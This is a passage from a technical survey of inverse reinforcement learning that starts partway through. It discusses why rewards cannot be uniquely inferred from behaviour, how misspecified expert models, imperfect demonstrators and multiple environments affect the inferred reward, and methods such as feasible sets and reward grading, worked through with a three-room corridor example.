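Choosing a policy for the wrong reward can lead to a large loss. The regret of a policy under a reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's value. A policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable values under $R$, so at least one of them is at least half that difference. It follows, as Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 for a related problem, that for every policy there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. Someone who wants to help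 the agent but knows nothing about its planner can't rule out that this is the agent's actual reward.

### Does simplicity help?

The usual response to results of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this preference doesn't single out the right pair:

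1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into the planner that ignores the reward, or into the reward for imitation. The pairs in the last two rows of the table are therefore nearly as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged. Every pair has an opposite of about the same complexity.

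They then conjecture that the pair most people would call reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number affects what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also vary between cultures, between people and within one person over time.

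That conjecture is the easiest part to dispute. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If people have something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute both, and a pair built from the finished policy would then be slightly longer. The argument about opposites is also weaker than it looks. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the two reversals add ten bits, the opposite pair is about a thousand times less likely. But program length depends on the programming language, and a different language could remove those ten bits or even make the opposite pair shorter. It is therefore hard to rely on such a small difference to decide what somebody wants.

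Another objection is that the argument would count equally against simplicity in physics, where one can shift content between the laws and the initial conditions without changing any prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by an author of the paper, explains that this is harmless in physics because if two theories always make the same predictions, either will do for prediction, and it doesn't matter which is more probable. The post contrasts this with preferences, and the corridor shows the difference. The first two rows of the table predict the same behaviour, but carrying the agent from room 1 to room 3 helps it only if the first row is right.

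People do judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the self-defeating planner. Ng and Russell's optimality assumption is a very strong normative assumption.

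### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

Researchers have tried weaker assumptions that describe people better. Skalse and Abate (2024) review several in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Evans and colleagues modelled agents that discount hyperbolically, as people often seem to, and Singh and colleagues modelled different attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data before learning the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model can produce large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

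No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to a given kind of behaviour if the reward inferred from that behaviour always has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the optimality model is not robust to any departure from it. In the version of the model where the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes, the observer infers a reward under which the expert's actions are exactly the optimal ones. If those actions are not exactly the optimal ones under the true reward, the two rewards have different optimal policies.

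Models in which the expert is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions work better. The common Boltzmann model still gives the right optimal policies if the best actions are the expert's most frequent ones in every state. This condition allows occasional mistakes, but not an expert who always stays in room 1.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount. Even a slightly wrong discount is not guaranteed to give a reward with similar optimal policies, though Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows this by measuring the distance between two rewards after removing differences due to shaping, scale and how a reward is divided among possible next states. The distance runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. If the observer's discount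 differs at all from the expert's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment where actions matter. At a distance of 0.5, the two standardised rewards, as vectors, are 60 degrees apart.

In the corridor, a difference of 0.01 in the discount can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the agent receives −180 when it enters room 3, 21 for each step it stays there, 201 when it leaves, and nothing for all other steps. Entering is like making a savings deposit, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the agent's patience. At a discount of 0.9, entering from room 2 and staying is worth $-180 + 0.9 \times 210 = 9$, so the agent goes to room 3 and remains. At 0.89, the best it can do after entering is to leave at once, which is worth $-180 + 0.89 \times 201 \approx -1.1$, so it stays out. An observer who assumes 0.9 and sees an agent with a discount of 0.89 avoid room 3 will conclude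 that room 3 is unattractive. Yet at 0.9 the agent's true reward ranks policies the same way as (0, 0, 1), because it is (0, 0, 1) plus a shaping term.

The same thing happens with transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the next state. In an earlier example, "right" succeeded four times in five, so adding 1 for each success and subtracting 4 for each failure left the expected reward unchanged. If we instead add 1,000 for each success and subtract 4,000 for each failure, and the true success rate is 81 per cent, going right brings an extra 50 on average, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

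This is consistent with the earlier result that a small error in the transitions moves the feasible set only slightly when rewards can depend on the action. That result measures how close rewards are numerically, and two rewards can be very close and still rank policies in opposite ways. For example, one reward could give 0.001 in room 3 and the other −0.001, with both giving zero in every other room.

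Small errors in the observed policy can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. A very weak reward and its negative both lead a Boltzmann agent to act almost at random, so nearly identical policies can come from opposite rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness when the set of possible rewards is broad enough. The optimality model isn't continuous, but it still fails, because rewards that rank policies differently, such as (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1), can share the same optimal policy.

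These theorems describe what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. They allow rewards that few people would consider, like the deposit. When rewards depend only on the state, with $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$, lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.89 only lowers the limit on $R_1$ from 0.9 to 0.89. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In the extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, the discount does not affect which policies are optimal.

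### Allowing a limited loss

Another repair keeps the inequalities but relaxes them. The observer no longer assumes that the expert is optimal, only that it loses at most $\varepsilon$. If $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected discounted total that policy $\pi$ collects under reward $r$ from the starting distribution, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, the condition is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_E, r) \le \varepsilon$$

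The left-hand side is convex in the reward, so the feasible set remains convex. The constraint limits how much reward the expert loses through mistakes, without requiring a model of how the expert makes them.

In the corridor, suppose the mistaken expert is equally likely to start in each room. Under the true reward, it loses 8.1 when it starts in room 1 and nothing when it starts in the others, an average of 2.7. With $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$ fixed again, the observer must put $R_1$ between 0.9 and 1 when $\varepsilon = 0$. When $\varepsilon = 2.7$, the range is from 0 to about 1.53, which just includes the true value but also includes values 50% higher than room 3's reward. Lazzati and colleagues note that, in general, allowing a single expert to be suboptimal can only enlarge the feasible set.

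They also consider an observer who knows a positive lower limit on the expert's loss. This limit rules out zero, constant rewards and the reward for imitation, because the expert loses nothing under any of them. But the set of remaining rewards is no longer convex in general, so a linear program can't describe it.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also measured in units of reward. Dividing a reward by 1,000 divides the expert's loss by 1,000, so any reward passes the test if it is scaled down enough. An observer who uses $\varepsilon$ must fix the scale of the reward, which the original inequalities didn't require.

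### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

Imperfect experts can narrow the feasible set if the observer also has an optimal one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* gives the example of a racing team that has recordings of a professional driver, test drivers and newcomers, and some idea of how far each falls short. For each imperfect expert $i$, the observer knows an upper limit $\xi_i$ on that expert's loss from any state.

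The explicit form of the feasible rewards stays the same, with values $V$ and losses $A$ for the actions that the optimal expert avoids. Each imperfect expert adds a limit on those losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right] \le \xi_i \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The sum is the total loss from expert $i$'s deviations from the optimal expert. It includes only actions that the imperfect expert takes and the optimal expert doesn't, so an imperfect expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one rules out no additional rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an expert whose limit on loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more also rules out no additional rewards, because no agent can lose more than that.

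Suppose the observer sees one corridor expert who always goes right and is optimal, and another who mistakenly stays in room 1 and loses at most 8.1. With $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$, the first expert's behavior only requires $R_1$ to be at most 0.9. Staying in room 1 loses $8.1 - 9R_1$, so the bound on the second expert's loss also requires $R_1$ to be at least 0. If the observer believed that the second expert lost at most 4.5, $R_1$ would have to be at least 0.4, which excludes the true reward.

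These limits remove rewards under which mistakes greatly reduce the return, the kind that Ng and Russell's selection rule favours. They never remove the zero reward, constant rewards or shaped versions of the zero reward, so the set can shrink a lot and still contain its least informative rewards.

### Doing without an optimal expert

In May 2026 Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption of an optimal expert altogether. Their observer has recordings from $K$ imperfect demonstrators and a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on the loss of each. The feasible rewards are those under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

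Their linear program uses occupancy measures multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that each demonstrator's visits $d_k(s,a)$ add up to 1. The unknowns are the rewards, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and a function $v$ of the states:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\sum_s \nu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) &\le \varepsilon_k && \text{for every demonstrator } k \\
v(s) &\ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') && \text{for every state and action}
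\end{aligned}
$$

The function $v$ is the same kind of ceiling as in the duality form for a single expert, but here a single ceiling applies to all the demonstrators. Kim and colleagues pick a reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as a random policy.

A new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. It is certain to shrink it if

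$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}$$

where $Z$ is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of its discounted time that the new one spends outside $Z$. To see why, spread the reward evenly over $Z$. The earlier demonstrators then earn the maximum of $1/|Z|$ at every step, so this reward was feasible before. The new demonstrator falls short by $\alpha/|Z|$, so its limit excludes it. The condition is demanding. If earlier demonstrators visited 400 pairs and the new one spends half its time elsewhere, its limit must be below 0.00125.

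The recovery theorems concern an optimal expert whom nobody has observed, with visits $d^*$. They bound how much this expert could lose under any reward in the feasible set, assuming that the limits $\varepsilon_k$ exclude none of the rewards the observer hopes to recover. By one theorem, the loss is at most

$$\sum_{s,a} \bigl|d(s,a) - d^*(s,a)\bigr| + \varepsilon$$

for any weighted average $d$ of the demonstrators' visits, with $\varepsilon$ the same average of their limits. This is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

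The other theorem doesn't need such a mixture. Take a wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal expert would lose more than $\delta$. Suppose that for every such reward there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes the optimal expert optimal, with two properties. Under $r'$ the demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of its limit, and moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ increases the optimal expert's lead over the demonstrator. Writing $L(r,d)$ for the loss under $r$ of an agent with visits $d$, and $r \cdot d$ for the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, we get

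$$L(\tilde r, d_k) = L(\tilde r, d^*) + \tilde r \cdot (d^* - d_k) > \delta + r' \cdot (d^* - d_k) = \delta + L(r', d_k) \ge \varepsilon_k$$

The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ would exceed its limit, so $\tilde r$ isn't feasible. Under every remaining reward, the optimal expert loses at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds only if the limits $\varepsilon_k$ are nearly tight, so an observer who cautiously sets them far above the real losses doesn't get it.

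Kim and colleagues tested the program on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, each a shortcut from one square to another. Every demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise walked as if there were none. In one version, demonstrator $k$ knew the first $k$ portals, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single portal. The researchers set every limit to 0.1, recorded 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and compared the program with a maximum-entropy method, which assumes noisy choices. The score is the optimal policy's loss under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

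| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result for the narrow experts is the most striking, because no demonstrator knows more than one of the 20 portals. Adding more of these experts hardly improves the maximum-entropy method, because it fits the pooled behaviour, in which most demonstrators walk past any given portal.

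However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, so the score alone doesn't show that a reward is informative, though the rule for selecting a reward discourages constants. The limits of 0.1 were also loose. No agent can lose more than the largest single reward, so every reward whose largest entry is at most 0.1 is automatically feasible. The condition that guarantees shrinkage would require earlier demonstrators to have visited fewer than ten state-action pairs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the selection rule, which also benefits from more varied demonstrators.

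A test with a language model avoids the blind spot. The tasks were arithmetic problems that require between one and five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues trained a scorer on top of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using penalties instead of strict constraints, and checked how often it scored the optimal answer above one with at most one wrong call. A constant reward would score 0.5 on this test. The feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than a constant reward, because it rewarded the errors that most of the demonstrators made.

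All of this requires the limits $\varepsilon_k$, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them while watching the penalties and the performance on held-out data. But in the exact linear program, the observer can never tell from demonstrations alone that a limit is too low, because constant rewards keep the feasible set from being empty even when all the limits are zero. The observer needs another source of information about how badly the demonstrators perform. Known differences in performance between demonstrators would help, since each adds a linear constraint that constant rewards violate, but somebody who can already judge the behaviour has to supply them too.

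## Can the recovered reward be trusted in a different environment?

Ng and Russell wanted the reward because they expected it to transfer better than the policy. In a related argument from 1976, the economist Robert Lucas said that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their past decisions may not predict what they will do under a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Lucas to explain why finding a reward that fits may not be enough. Predicting an agent's behavior in a changed environment may require the specific reward it faces.

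In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) all make "always go right" the only optimal policy. Suppose somebody locks the door between rooms 2 and 3, so that "right" in room 2 leaves the agent where it is. An agent with the first reward is then indifferent between rooms 1 and 2, an agent with the second prefers room 2, and an agent with the third prefers room 1.

If the expert's true reward is (0.5, 0, 1) and the expert starts in room 1, staying there is now worth 5. An apprentice who copied the expert's policy walks to room 2 and collects only 0.5. An apprentice with the reward (0, 0, 1), which Ng and Russell's program returns just below the threshold, has no reason to prefer either room and may do equally badly.

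The earlier example with the rewired controls was an easier test, because the agent could still visit the same rooms in the same order. If a state-only reward made moving up the corridor strictly best before the rewiring, it still does afterwards. Locking room 3 removes the option the expert chose, so the apprentice needs to know the expert's second choice, which the expert never had to reveal.

### Watching the same expert elsewhere

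One remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. Each environment gives its own cone of feasible rewards, and if the expert's reward stays the same, it lies in all of them. The intersection of these cones is also a convex cone, so a linear program can still search it.

Suppose the true reward is (0.5, 0, 1), and the observer sets $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$. The expert's behavior in the original corridor shows only that $R_1$ is at most 0.9. With room 3 locked, the expert settles in room 1, so $R_1$ is at least 0. If the door is instead unlocked but sticks, so that "right" in room 2 works one time in ten, trying the door until it opens is worth 4.74 from room 2. An expert in room 1 stays there, so $10R_1$ is at least 4.74. An expert in room 2 keeps trying the door instead of going back, so $9R_1$ is at most 4.74. $R_1$ is therefore between 0.47 and 0.53.

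How much the observer learned depended on how often the door happened to work. If it had worked one time in five, the expert would have gone right from every room, and the observer would have learned only that $R_1$ is at most 0.64.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to choose the environments. Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't, which they call representational. No experiment can determine the unit of reward or its zero point, or rule out the zero reward. To set the unit and zero point aside, they rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions are equal. They use "experimental" for the remaining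 ambiguity, such as whether the reward is (0, 0.5, 1) or (0.5, 0, 1).

If the observer can create any transition probabilities, a short procedure removes the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which is at least as good. Keep the winners and repeat until one best state remains, then find a worst state in the same way.
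2. In every other state, let the agent either stay forever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. If it accepts, the state's rescaled reward is at most $p$. If it declines, the reward is at least $p$. Each new gamble halves the range.

The second step works on all the states at once, so the procedure needs on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments for $d$ states and a precision of $\varepsilon$. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, 21 environments are enough. Decision theorists use the same kind of gamble to measure a person's utilities.

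Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an observer to have this much control. When only some environments are available, they propose a greedy rule. The observer picks the environment in which the expert's least informative response would remove the most volume from the set of candidate rewards. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove some volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume with $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume.

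They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes, where the observer could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The score was the largest error in any square's estimated reward. With a single maze, the best combination of maze and penalty $\lambda$ left an error above 5, which is worse than guessing 5 for every square. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27, while the better of two rules that picked mazes at random had 0.97. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The true reward was again mostly zero, which suits the L1 penalty that selected the final answer, but all the methods had this advantage.

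Amin and Singh's follow-up with Nan Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also bounds how many mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

### What a noisy expert reveals

Other researchers need only two environments, but they assume a different expert. An entropy-regularised expert maximises its reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the actions. The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. Such an expert takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

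$$\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ include the entropy bonus. An optimal expert reveals only which actions have a negative or zero advantage, whereas this expert's frequencies reveal the size of every advantage. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards consistent with its policy are

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

for any function $V$ of the states. This resembles the explicit form for an optimal expert, but the observer now knows the last term. In an environment with 20 states and 4 actions, 20 free numbers remain instead of 80.

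If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough to determine it up to a constant, and the corridor is such an environment. At a temperature of 1, an expert with the reward (0, 0.5, 1) goes right from room 1 about 71 per cent of the time, while an expert with (0.5, 0, 1) does so about 52 per cent. Exactly optimal experts with these two rewards would behave identically.

This extra information depends on the noise model. The observer must know $\tau$, which also fixes the scale of the reward because it is measured in the same units. If the expert goes left out of habit, an observer using the formula will mistake the habit for a preference.

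For rewards that depend on the action, the observer also needs the expert's policy in a second environment or under a second discount. The same reward must fit both policies, which gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with the expert's values in the two environments as the unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", which means roughly that only a constant shaping term fits both.

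Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. With $S$ states and $k$ actions, and superscripts for the two environments, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2S-1$$

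In the corridor, the rank must be 5. Combining the original corridor with the one where room 3 is locked gives only 4. The lock changes only the two transitions through that door, so a shaping term that treats room 1 differently from the other two rooms fits both versions. Combining the original corridor with the rewired one gives 5. Rewiring added no information when the expert was optimal and the reward depended only on the state, but here it distinguishes an expert that likes pressing "right" from one that likes where "right" leads. Using two different discounts in the original corridor would also be enough.

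Rolland and colleagues checked 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair met the condition. Realistic problems can be harder, because if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts determines the reward. For example, a farmer may enjoy sunny days, but this enjoyment never shows in the farmer's choices because they don't affect the weather.

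For the same reason, an apprentice who has to act for the farmer doesn't need to know about it. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when every reward that fits two experts leads to the optimal policy in a third environment. They prove that this happens exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, and they give a rank condition for when this holds.

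In a windy grid with 400 states, a reward learned from four experts with different wind patterns gave the optimal policy under any other pattern, although the experts' behavior did not determine the reward itself. In a model of a firm's investment, also with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. Yet a reward learned from two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 predicted the optimal policy for a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

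### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it can be misleading when the observer has only recordings. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in one of two states. In the first environment its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the second they have a very small effect. The rank condition holds however small the effect is. But because actions have so little effect in these environments, the experts' behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which penalises the good state. In a third environment, where actions matter a lot, an agent that plans with the opposite reward loses about 4.8 steps' worth of reward.

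The problem resembles finding a point from two lines that cross there. If the lines are nearly parallel, a slight error in one of them moves the crossing a long way. Here each environment leaves a flat space of shaping terms undetermined, and the two spaces always share the constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how far apart the spaces are by their second principal angle $\theta_2$, which is the smallest angle between them once the shared constants are set aside. If each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, an agent that plans with this reward in any new environment loses at most

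$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under the true reward. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and on the type of entropy. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. The theorem also requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency.

The bound is far too loose to serve as an estimate. With the usual entropy, 4 actions, a discount of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards of at most 1 in size, it contains a factor of about $8 \times 10^{15}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. Their experiments support the general pattern. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recordings of each. Stronger winds increased the angle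 between the two experts' environments, and the recovered rewards worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls.

One expert can be enough if the new environment is similar to the old one, because the bound then depends on the largest principal angle between the two, which is small whenever their transition probabilities are close. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the new environment in advance. They solve the equations for both environments together instead of estimating the reward first and then planning with it. This removes the first-order effect of errors in the old environment's equations. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the comparison between the two approaches.

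All these guarantees rely on the expert's noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to get for an exactly optimal expert, the kind Ng and Russell assumed, unless the observer restricts the possible rewards or makes special assumptions about the feasible sets.

### Saving demonstrations

Changing a simulator or moving objects in a laboratory is often cheaper than paying a skilled person for another demonstration. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore lets the learner choose each new environment based on earlier demonstrations, but it gives no guarantee about how many demonstrations the learner needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee when the expert is entropy-regularised with a known temperature and the reward is a weighted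 sum of known features.

Their learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first goes through them in turn until its estimate of the reward is reasonably reliable. After that, it always picks the environment where new recordings should add the most information about the reward. To find it, the learner calculates how strongly the optimal policy in each environment responds to changes in the reward, and compares this with what earlier recordings have established. If the first phase takes at most half the budget and the learner doesn't collect too many recordings per round, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recordings, apart from logarithmic factors.

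This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments on the list, although the length of the first phase does. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, the same analysis gives a bound that grows with that number. In an environment outside the list, a further error may remain no matter how much data the learner has, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed ones reveal.

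Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares each. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 recordings to match the result of going through the mazes in turn with 100. The version with the first phase, the one the theorem covers, caught up after about 60 recordings.

The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the noisy expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. An exactly optimal expert would reveal much less, because it could move in any way when all its options are equally good.

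In another test, Villin and colleagues gave the learners 100 recordings from 10 environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured each learner's largest loss over 1,000 new environments. In one version, the 10 environments all differed from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some were much alike and others were not. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's policy directly, and robust imitation learns one policy from several environments.

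| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when some differed more than others. When they all differed to a similar degree, going through them in turn worked almost as well. In both versions, IRL from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the policy, the opposite of what Ng and Russell expected. The recovered reward transferred better only when the learner had watched the expert in several environments.

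## What can replace the original rules for choosing a reward?

An observer who can watch the expert in only one environment still has a large feasible set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli describe Ng and Russell's rule of maximising margins as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation. Later researchers have instead returned the whole set, graded the rewards, averaged them, or replaced the inequalities with a probability model of the expert's choices.

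### Returning the whole set

In 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed the feasible set as the output of IRL. As Lazzati and colleagues put it in *Offline Inverse RL*, this postpones the choice of a single reward. The environment and the expert's policy determine the set completely, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong, which made results like the Hausdorff bounds possible. Reporting the whole set also leaves every candidate available to test against later evidence. For example, an observer who has kept both (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) can discard one after seeing what the expert does when room 3 is locked.

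The set can also be used to check a reward that somebody has already written down. Lazzati and colleagues ask for a polynomial-time test of whether a candidate belongs to the set, and they propose using it as a sanity check. Even if limited data makes the estimate of the full set rough, a candidate that passes the test for the inner set almost certainly makes the expert exactly optimal.

But a program can't list infinitely many rewards, and a planner needs exactly one. In practice, the program outputs either a list of inequalities or the explicit form with the values $V$ and losses $A$ left open. In the second case, the choice of reward is left to whoever fills in $V$ and $A$.

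In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues show that the choice of reward can greatly change how well a policy appears to perform. Suppose a policy departs from the expert's at the first step and never reaches any state the expert visits after that. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the problem lasts $H$ steps, the feasible set contains one reward under which this policy earns a total of 0 and another under which it earns $H$. Any single reward the observer returns therefore misjudges the policy by at least $H/2$ in one of the two cases. They explain that the apparently stronger guarantees in earlier papers implicitly assume the algorithm knows the $V$ and $A$ of the true reward.

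### Grading rewards by the expert's loss

Membership in the feasible set is all or nothing. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. Two candidate rewards give 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, but the first gives 0.99 for the muffin and the second gives 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the feasible set excludes both, even though the first comes within 0.01 of doing so.

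Their alternative is to score each reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it:

$$\overline{C}(r) = \max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_E, r)$$

This is the same loss that the tolerance $\varepsilon$ limited for imperfect experts. Lower scores are better, and the feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero. The two candidates score 0.01 and 1.

Grading also makes IRL possible in large state spaces, where learning the feasible set takes too many queries. The proof that it takes too many uses a one-step problem with $S$ states and two actions. The observer knows that the reward is some number $\theta$ for the first action, the same in every state, and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, the two actions must be equally good, so $\theta$ must be 0. The observer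 has to check every state to tell these cases apart, so a problem with a million states takes a million queries even though only one number is unknown.

This problem is a linear MDP, in which known features determine both the rewards and the transitions. That structure makes ordinary reinforcement learning efficient in large state spaces, but it doesn't help here because it doesn't restrict the expert's policy.

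The score avoids the problem because the odd state hardly affects it. If the agent is equally likely to start in each of the million states, an expert who deviates in one of them loses only a millionth of $\theta$. The observer can miss that state and still grade $\theta = 1$ almost correctly.

The algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate reward at a time and accepts or rejects it:

1. Explore the environment until the data are good enough to plan for any reward that might come up later.
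2. Add up the candidate reward along each of the expert's recordings, and average the totals.
3. Use the exploration data to estimate the highest total that any policy could collect under the candidate.
4. Subtract the expert's average from that total, and accept the candidate if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the probability of failure, it is enough to have the following amounts of data, where $d$ is the number of features:

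| Environment | Expert recordings | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ states and $A$ actions | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The second row doesn't depend on the number of states. With only one candidate reward to grade, the number of expert recordings needed doesn't depend on the number of states or features. In a ten-step problem with rewards between −1 and 1, about 3,500 recordings are enough to estimate the expert's total reward to within 0.5 with 97.5 per cent probability.

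The algorithm can misjudge only candidates whose true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. An observer can lower the threshold by $\varepsilon$ to avoid accepting bad rewards, or raise it by $\varepsilon$ to avoid rejecting good ones. Lazzati and colleagues prove all this but report no experiments.

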